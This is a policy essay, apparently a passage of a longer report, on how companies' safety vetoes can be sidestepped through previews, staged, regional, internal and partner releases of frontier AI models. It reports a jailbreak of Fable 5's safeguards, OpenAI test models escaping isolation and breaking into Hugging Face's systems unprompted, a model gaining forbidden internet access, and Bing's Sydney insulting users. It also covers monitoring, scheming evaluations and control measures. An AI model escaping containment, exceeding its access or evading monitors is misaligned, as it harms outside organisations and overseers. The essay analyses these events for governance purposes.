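The EU definition leaves the least room to argue that a preview isn't a release. Supplying a model counts even if it is free, and the Commission's examples include a chatbot on a website and access through a developer interface. The research exception covers only models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". It ends once the public can use a model commercially supplied in the EU, even if the product's name includes the word "research".

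The Commission also treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, whatever the developer does to it later. On that reading, Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview were one model, which reached the market when the Experimental version came out in March 2025. The Act's duties did not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they began that August, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

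The EU phrase would nevertheless make a poor trigger for a veto. A model can be first supplied only once, so a committee whose approval was required only for "placing on the market" would decide once, perhaps on a modest early version, and have no say over upgrades. The Act avoids this problem because its duties continue for the whole life of the model. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and they concern only the EU market, so they don't cover a launch that leaves out Europe.

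OpenAI now works with all three definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the Californian and European ones and notes that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on computing thresholds. The difference could matter for a small model with one dangerous skill, which might use too little computing power to meet California's definition but still need a full review under OpenAI's own policy.

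### Payment, numbers and withdrawal

Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 were all releases in the plain sense of the word. A trial with 50 testers is also a release in that sense, but it hardly needs a committee's vote. A useful test for which releases need a vote has to separate small trials from launches that are labelled as something else.

Whether a company charges for a model is a poor test of whether the model counts as released. In these cases, the free model went to anyone who wanted it, while the expensive one went first to a narrower group. Charging is some evidence against a claim that a launch is mainly research, but not charging doesn't prove the claim, because a company can give a model away to win users from a rival.

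The number of users is more informative, but nobody knows it when a committee has to decide. The company can, however, name the testers, cap the places and set an end date, and a committee can check all of this in advance. A launch with open sign-up and no cap is a public release even if only 900 people join in the first week. Limiting the number of users doesn't guarantee safety, though. If a model is very good at hacking, who its users are may matter more than how many there are, which is why Anthropic offered Mythos only to organisations it trusted.

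Whether the company can withdraw access also matters. Once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so it can't take the model back even if it called the launch experimental. It can still switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. Data Phoenix reported that OpenAI was still considering whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers, so that preview was provisional at least in this respect.

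Access to a model can be easy to interrupt, but switching it off doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. The public had used it for three days when the US government restricted it on 12 June because of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that affected cybersecurity. Users around the world had it back on 1 July.

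It also matters who can withdraw a preview. A safety committee that can end a preview itself can reasonably let one begin on weaker evidence, with a limited group of users and a date for review. If only management can end it, the committee's only real chance to refuse comes before outsiders get access, so it should treat the preview as the release.

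## When staged and regional releases are safety practice

In a staged release, a company makes a model available to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue. The first stage is often a preview. With simple arithmetic, the company can estimate how much it can learn from one group of users before it admits the next, and how much harm may occur in the meantime.

### The arithmetic of a clean stage

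Suppose a model fails seriously in a fraction *p* of sessions, and that the sessions are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* sessions without a failure, a company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

If a company runs 10,000 test sessions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A release stage of a million sessions without a failure would lower that limit to 3 in a million, but the company has to begin the stage knowing only what the 10,000 tests showed. If the rate is 3 in 10,000, a million sessions with real people will include about 300 failures.

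A stage with *k* times as many sessions as the failure-free record before it could produce about 3*k* failures. Going from 10,000 sessions to 100,000 risks about 30 failures, and if that stage is clean, going on to a million again risks about 30. The size of each stage is therefore a safety decision, and a committee that approves "a staged release" without approving the sizes has left that decision to management.

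The figure of 300 also holds only if nobody intervenes. At 3 failures in 10,000, the first would occur after about 3,300 sessions on average, and a company that noticed it immediately could stop there. If the company took three days to notice, at 100,000 sessions a day, about 90 more failures would follow. Poor monitoring also weakens the evidence from clean sessions. A company that detects only one failure in ten can conclude from a million apparently clean sessions only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, rather than 3 in a million.

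The independence assumption is the weakest part. It is reasonable for accidents, such as a model giving bad medical advice to ordinary users. But attackers search for a weakness and share it once they find it, so the failure rate can jump from zero to high overnight. A stage limited to trusted users reveals even less about attackers, because it keeps them out.

Waiting for a failure is the wrong method for the worst harms. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that, while experience from past deployments is an important source of information about existing risks, new kinds of severe harm may need significant safeguards before anyone has been harmed.

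### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages based on model size rather than number of users. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February 2019, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases allowed the company to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

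OpenAI developed the plan as it went. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, OpenAI announced in a May update, three months after publishing the smallest version, that it would release the model in stages. In August OpenAI said it expected to release the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

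Four research institutions studied the larger versions in the meantime. OpenAI reported what they and its own staff had found when it released the full model:

- In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.
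- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had said that a working detector would probably need 99.9% or better.
- OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The small rise in credibility made OpenAI more willing to publish, but the propaganda and detection results were reasons for caution. The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that none occurred, because OpenAI could not see what people did with their copies of the published weights. It acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

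Withholding the model also gained less time than it might have. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his replication against OpenAI's strategy, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was withholding the model to get attention. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

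By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI could have treated its remaining caution as pointless. It said it kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. That is a reason to finish the process, but it is not evidence that the model was safe.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic had a more specific worry about Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in software with little human help. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 might do, whereas releasing Mythos to anyone with a credit card would give attackers ways into almost all the world's software.

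On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Some partners had already used it for several weeks. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), limited the partners to defensive work, meaning finding and fixing flaws in important systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and promised a public report within 90 days. It had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of that class widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky model.

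The software developer Simon Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Anthropic stated in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its safety policy, so management could have lifted the restriction without breaking that policy.

#### What the partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated high or critical in those projects. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical.

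Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 of the serious open-source flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the low number of patches strange and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic's explanation is that the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw had not yet run out, that it was probably undercounting patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. The secrecy is defensible because publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders dependent on Anthropic's account.

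Anthropic learned that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that defenders would need more time to benefit from their head start, which laboratory tests could not have shown. It learned little about how often strangers would misuse the model, because it had chosen partners who were unlikely to misuse it.

#### What went wrong

The limit on who could use the model failed on the first day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private Discord channel got in by guessing the model's web address. Someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access about two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access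 went beyond the contractor's systems.

Leaks from a restricted stage can be more permanent. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The intruders in the Anthropic case had only found a way to use the model, and Anthropic could still shut off their access.

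#### How access widened

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a new model of the same class, to the public. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the safeguards "now robust enough for a general release". Separate AI systems check each request, and if it concerns hacking, or most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model answers instead. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that switches off the safeguards in general, though the UK AI Security Institute had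 made progress towards one in a brief test. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, went only to the existing partners.

The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "developed" meant "finished testing". Anthropic later said it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, so the work was well under way on 2 June. Even so, a reader of that day's announcement would not have expected a public launch seven days later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version in under three months.

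The evidence for Fable 5 came mainly from attempts to break its safeguards, not from the partners' clean record. This was appropriate, because the partners were using a different model for approved work. But relying on it meant that access jumped from about 200 organisations to what Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described as "hundreds of millions of people", without first testing the new safeguards on a smaller part of the public. Anthropic did describe its rollout to subscribers as coming "in stages", but those stages depended on its computing capacity.

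Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw both models. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new safeguard now blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

### Starting in one country

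A company can also stage a release by region. If it starts in one country, it may learn how well safeguards work in that country's main language, what local scams people try, and whether staff can handle complaints while there are still few of them. It learns much less about the next country if people there speak another language or use the model for different work.

A regional release also concentrates the risk. If a million-session trial produces 300 failures in one country, people elsewhere later get a safer model partly because people in that country were exposed to those failures. Users can agree to a trial if the company tells them about it, but someone who receives a fraudulent message written with the model hasn't agreed to anything. Companies launching software also don't usually ask participants for informed consent, as researchers running drug trials do. Telling the national regulator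 beforehand and giving it a way to stop the trial would partly substitute for that consent.

A worse reason for choosing a country is that its rules are weak. Suppose a company launches first where no law requires it to report incidents, then shows its safety committee six months without a reported incident. The record looks good partly because nobody had to report anything. The committee can ask whether the company would have picked the same country if the rules were the same everywhere. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved the model, which raises both this question and the question of who controls a partner.

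Leaving a region out for legal reasons is different from staging. A company may keep a model out of the EU because its paperwork isn't ready, or because it expects the model to fail a legal requirement there. Either way, the launch is a full release everywhere else, and the safety committee should treat it as one. The committee should also ask to see the legal advice, because if the obstacle is a real hazard, people outside the EU face it too.

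The US order that stopped Fable 5 barred foreign nationals from using the new models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A company that plans to release a model in one country first has a similar practical problem, because it has to be able to keep out users in other countries.

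Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, before the foreign partners did. The government's approval set that order. Although it resembles a regional stage, nothing suggests that Anthropic was using American organisations to find out whether foreign ones could safely have the model.

### Tests for a genuine stage

Five tests help distinguish a stage that serves safety from a full launch in instalments. The company should fix the stages in advance, cap the number of people exposed, monitor what happens, and be able to withdraw the model. The veto-holder should make a fresh decision before each stage. The 2019 and 2026 releases met some of these tests better than others.

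| Test | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stages fixed in advance** | Partly: OpenAI announced them after the first release | No: Anthropic gave a goal but no sizes or dates for later stages | No safety stages; the public got access at once |
| **Cap on exposure** | On the size of the model, not the number of users | About 50 organisations, then about 200, but outsiders got in | None |
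| **Monitoring** | Partners' research and public signs of misuse | Partners' reports, but intruders reportedly kept access for two weeks | Automatic checks, and logs that Anthropic keeps for 30 days |
| **Ability to withdraw** | None after publication | Yes | Yes, and Anthropic used it |
| **Fresh decision by a veto-holder** | No separate veto-holder known | Anthropic decided for itself | Anthropic decided; the government intervened after launch |

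The staged release of GPT-2 was a careful way to publish research, but OpenAI could not have reversed any of the stages. The Mythos Preview programme comes closest to good practice, despite the break-in, because Anthropic limited a known danger and learned something important. The programme did not circumvent a veto, since Anthropic's policy did not require the restriction and there is no sign that anyone refused a wider launch. Fable 5 is better described as a general release with strong safeguards than as the last stage of a trial.

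These verdicts would change if a safety committee had held a veto only over "general release". Management could then have given about 200 organisations access to Mythos Preview without a committee vote, even though Anthropic estimated that, for most of those added in June, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

The last test is the hardest for outsiders to check. For example, OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get the model first, but a phased rollout may involve one approval or several.

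### Do later stages become automatic?

A sceptic can accept all five tests and still expect the later decisions to be a formality. Each stage brings in customers who want more, while rivals catch up. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Such arguments support widening access at every stage, whatever the previous stage revealed.

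The record partly supports the sceptic. OpenAI completed its 2019 plan on roughly the schedule it had announced, and Anthropic's public position on safeguards changed within a week. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that the newest version with reduced safeguards is still available only to organisations the company has vetted. Later stages can stall, at least when a company can sell a safer version to everyone else.

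The default when nobody decides matters a great deal. In August 2019 OpenAI planned to go ahead with the next stage unless something changed its mind. A committee can instead require that access stay at its present level, or end on a set date, unless the committee votes to widen it. Management then has to make the case for the next stage, though the committee would still need a deadline for voting.

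It also helps to write down beforehand which results would stop the next stage. OpenAI said misuse might change its plan, and Anthropic said it needed better safeguards, but neither announcement gave a numerical threshold. A committee could approve 100,000 sessions on the condition that it reconsiders the decision after a single confirmed case of serious harm. Management could still dispute whether a case was serious, but it would have to make that argument to the committee.

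Finally, someone other than management could choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" for this, partly because outside auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that a partner will sometimes find and document a weakness anyway. But Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. A small firm that depends on early access might keep a failure to itself, and the committee would then wrongly believe that the stage had gone without problems.

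## Use inside the company before any release

A developer's own staff have usually been using a model for some time before the first stage of its release to outsiders. A veto over release doesn't cover this internal use. A company can test a model, use it for coding and research, and give it wide access to company systems for months, and the safety committee may have nothing to approve until someone proposes a launch.

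At OpenAI, a model in internal use can reach the internet, staff messages on Slack, and the company's source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the safeguards that OpenAI described in November 2026. OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a major change in risk because the model's actions can then directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

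A release veto keeps a model in-house, which removes most of the risk that strangers will get its help with a biological weapon. The veto is not enough if the model itself might act against its instructions, because that risk begins as soon as the model runs with access to anything valuable, even inside the company.

Internal use can also weaken a veto that the committee has already issued. Suppose a committee refuses to release a model, and the company uses that model to write its software and to produce training data for a smaller one. The company then asks the committee to approve only the smaller model. Customers get much of the benefit of the refused model, and the committee never has to consider what the refused model did inside the company. This may be a sensible compromise, and it is circumvention only if the veto was meant to control the company's own use of the model as well as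 outsiders' access to it.

### Two OpenAI documents compared

Internal use comes up in both OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models that only staff use** | Covers significant agents that substantially advance the frontier | Covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight |
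| **Development** | Requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, whatever the release plans, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Allows further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Large-scale internal use** | Requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if it is rated High for cybersecurity | Has no equivalent rule |
| **Harm in view** | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
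| **Who settles doubts about coverage** | The SAG | Nobody named |
| **Penalties under SB 53 for a breach** | No | Yes |

Under SB 53, only the narrower of the two promises on internal use is legally enforceable. The law also requires reports to the state on the risks of internal use, normally every quarter, but these reports don't give anyone the power to stop a run.

OpenAI has not explained which internal cases the phrase "in some cases" includes. On a natural reading, it would include a model that disables its own monitoring but not one that an employee deliberately uses to attack a rival. Not For Private Gain calls the 2026 document a watered-down version of the older one. That description is fair for internal use, but the newer document has a much lower threshold for severe harm.

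OpenAI has also applied the older document's strictest rule flexibly. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Read strictly, the Preparedness Framework then required a halt, because OpenAI had not written its safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, reports that many Astra workloads were still on hold but some training and evaluation met new security requirements and could continue.

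OpenAI could argue that a provisional finding didn't trigger the halt, or that the new requirements were the safeguards the rule asked for. Both arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI was applying its own rule while it had a model to finish, and no outside body was responsible for judging whether its interpretation was right.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to test the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and targeted Hugging Face without being told to. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

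日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A committee that could veto only releases would therefore never have had to rule on it. The harm reached another company before such a committee would normally have started work.

People at OpenAI made decisions that a broader veto could have covered. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's own disclosures, notes that staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After an internal server failed on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. It then took about a week to realise that its own models were behind the break-in, and by then Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

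Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI ran the test internally to avoid the SSC, so the incident is better described as a gap in what a release veto covers than as circumvention. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the incident, and the warning signs in June support that view. But a rule requiring approval for tests likely to harm outsiders would have helped only if staff had recognised that this was such a test.

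It isn't clear that either of OpenAI's documents required anyone to approve the test. The Preparedness Framework refers to agents "deployed" internally, and OpenAI now classes work in an isolated environment as research, which comes before internal deployment. The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI pick a checkpoint for review during development, but only if OpenAI forecasts a possible severe risk. The Frontier Governance Framework is more relevant because the models did get around controls, but it too is mainly about deployed models, and no public estimate puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion.

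The SSC's role is mostly unknown. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC had any role in the events beforehand, or whether OpenAI had told it about earlier failures to contain its models. The agreement with California's attorney general puts the safety of "model development and deployment" under the committee's oversight, so an internal test is within its remit. It is unclear whether the committee could have stopped the test, because its power to halt releases would not have applied and the scope of its wider approval right is not public.

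Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after the companies accidentally left them in environments that were not isolated. It considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of these.

### Why a vote on every run would not work

One remedy is to extend the veto to internal use, but research would come to a standstill if a committee of part-time directors had to approve every internal run.

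OpenAI's response to the incident gives some idea of how expensive and disruptive even a partial stop is. It immediately paused work in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

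A stop delays safety research too. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which suggests that it thought those delays were especially harmful. (Alignment is the work of making models behave as their developers intend.)

Internal use can also produce evidence that a committee needs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff a model trained for long tasks. This use revealed failures that the usual tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. The episode supports learning through gradual deployment, as OpenAI argues, but it also means that the standard tests were inadequate for judging whether the model was ready for internal use.

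A board committee also could not reliably meet fast enough to handle an emergency. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, if its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

Staff may also struggle to meet the deadline. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, so any future delay will come mostly from people deciding whether to give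 the instruction.

A practical veto would apply to a few large steps, such as starting the biggest training runs or moving a model out of isolation. Staff could stop any run immediately without asking the committee.

### OpenAI's safeguards since November 2026

OpenAI's November account is organised around steps of this kind. The company uses four types of protection: training the model to behave as intended, limiting what the model can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The mix changes as the model moves through three stages:

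- **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolation from the internet and monitors all its activity. It relies mainly on isolation because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
- **Internal deployment.** Staff use the model for real work outside the isolated environment. OpenAI first tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, and adds the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public version will have.
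- **External deployment.** OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes a system card for its most advanced models, and brings in outside testers for the most capable. After launch it also investigates users who may be misusing the model.

According to the account, research now gets such strict controls because a model at this stage has not finished its safety training and may carry out huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually. Research projects can also be larger than anything a customer would run. OpenAI's example is a team of 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

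A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. This improves on a system in which the main decision comes just before launch, but it is less clear who can refuse to let a model advance. The SAG may examine the decisions at each stage, and the SSC oversees them. Oversight could mean that the SSC must agree before a model starts working on the company's source code, or that it hears about the decision a month later.

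### Proposals for outside scrutiny

Several research groups have proposed ways for outsiders to check internal use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) agrees that risks now appear earlier, during development. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help companies develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not want to impose requirements.

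Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, is more specific. It worked with OpenAI in 2025 on reducing such behaviour. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developer
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so
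- the model never attempted it during internal deployment
- the developer would notice if the model reasoned about it

The claim about internal deployment is hard to support unless the developer has monitored all internal use from the start. OpenAI could not have made that claim about the July tests, because the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI regards that standard as an aspiration for now. Even a weaker document would give a committee something definite to approve or reject months before a launch.

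Someone also has to check that the documents are true. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues, proposes giving independent assessors employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and records. They would examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and how well aligned the models are. The assessments would be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. The SSC would be an obvious body to receive those concerns, but unless its veto covers internal use, it may only be able to pass them on to management.

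OpenAI began a first phase of such assessments in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily. But he pointed out that Altman had promised in September to give evaluators the same level of access as employees, and that the new arrangement gave them less.

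## Release through partners, licensees and affiliates

A safety veto binds only the company that adopted it, so a partner with its own copy of a model, or a licence to build products on it, can launch on its own authority. Doing so may breach the partner's contract with the developer, but outsiders usually can't read that contract.

Sometimes a partner launches a model against the developer's wishes. In other cases the developer's management may welcome the launch, because a share of the partner's revenue can replace some of what a blocked release would have earned. Either way, the committee can't give orders to the partner. Its best chance to prevent the launch is to stop its own company from handing over the model, which it may have the authority to do.

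### The GPT-4 test in India

The best-known example is a test Microsoft ran in 2022 on users of its Bing search engine in India. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 to the public until March 2023, but Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had the model earlier. According to Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023), the company worked with GPT-4 "for months" before the release to combine it with web search.

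On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about Bing's experimental chatbot, code-named Sydney. Mollman (2023) recounts the complaint in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, whose headline quotes one of Sydney's insults. Gupta wrote that the chatbot turned rude after a comparison with another robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied with that insult and said nobody would listen.

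On 5 December another user argued with the chatbot about Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October. *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai, 2023) reports that the chatbot insisted the previous chief executive was still in charge and accused the user of spreading disinformation. Neither journalist could verify the transcripts, though both found them similar to what users saw later. The transcripts also don't show which model was running, since any model trained before October 2022 could have made the mistake about Twitter.

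Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023, and the chatbot soon told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but a user in Microsoft's India test, outside the lab, had reported something similar three months earlier. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* suggests that an analysis of the early feedback missed some cases. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns only after the February launch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023). If the India test was meant as a first stage of release, Microsoft doesn't seem to have acted on the warning it produced.

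#### Who knew at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told The New York Times that Microsoft had run the India test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the two companies' joint review body. He was repeating what others had told him. In the version the NZ Herald published, he added that the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

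Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the GPT-4 test in India informally and by chance, after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. This account comes from Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation that The New Yorker published in April 2026. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

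Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that Microsoft didn't tell OpenAI's leadership about the deployment at the time. Both can be true if OpenAI objected to a proposal and learned only later that Microsoft had gone ahead. Altman's silence at the meeting is hard to judge without knowing when he found out. Windows Central's *Sam Altman’s ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* describes a similar report about the meeting and notes that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

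Microsoft also appears to have given little weight to a later warning from OpenAI. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it built an early model into Bing, but Microsoft launched the product anyway.

#### Microsoft's three accounts

Microsoft's description of the test has changed over time:

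- In February 2023 it described Sydney as a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020.
- In June 2024 its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the DSB had approved it.
- In April 2026, after The New Yorker's investigation appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam.

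If the first statement is right, Microsoft could have added GPT-4 to a test that had started with something older. The second contradicts the third. Shaw's denial also made OpenAI's former employees look less credible for nearly two years. When 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that the India test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times and that Microsoft denied it.

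### Testimony, documents and press reports

The sworn evidence comes mainly from Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until its "Readiness Team" dissolved at the end of 2024. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. According to TechCrunch, she testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it. She didn't think this model posed a great risk, but she worried about the precedent because, once its models became more powerful, OpenAI would need safety processes that people reliably followed.

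Campbell's view of the risk makes her more credible, since it did not help the side that called her. But a safety researcher would not necessarily have seen the DSB's records, so her testimony is better evidence of what people at OpenAI understood than of what the DSB decided. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also testified about a model skipping safety review, but according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*, her evidence was about what Altman had told her concerning one of OpenAI's own launches.

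The forum posts date from the time of the test and show that members of the public were using a Microsoft chatbot, but they don't show that it ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's April 2023 paper confirms only that the company had GPT-4 early enough to have used it in the test. Neither company has published a DSB decision or a record showing that no one requested one.

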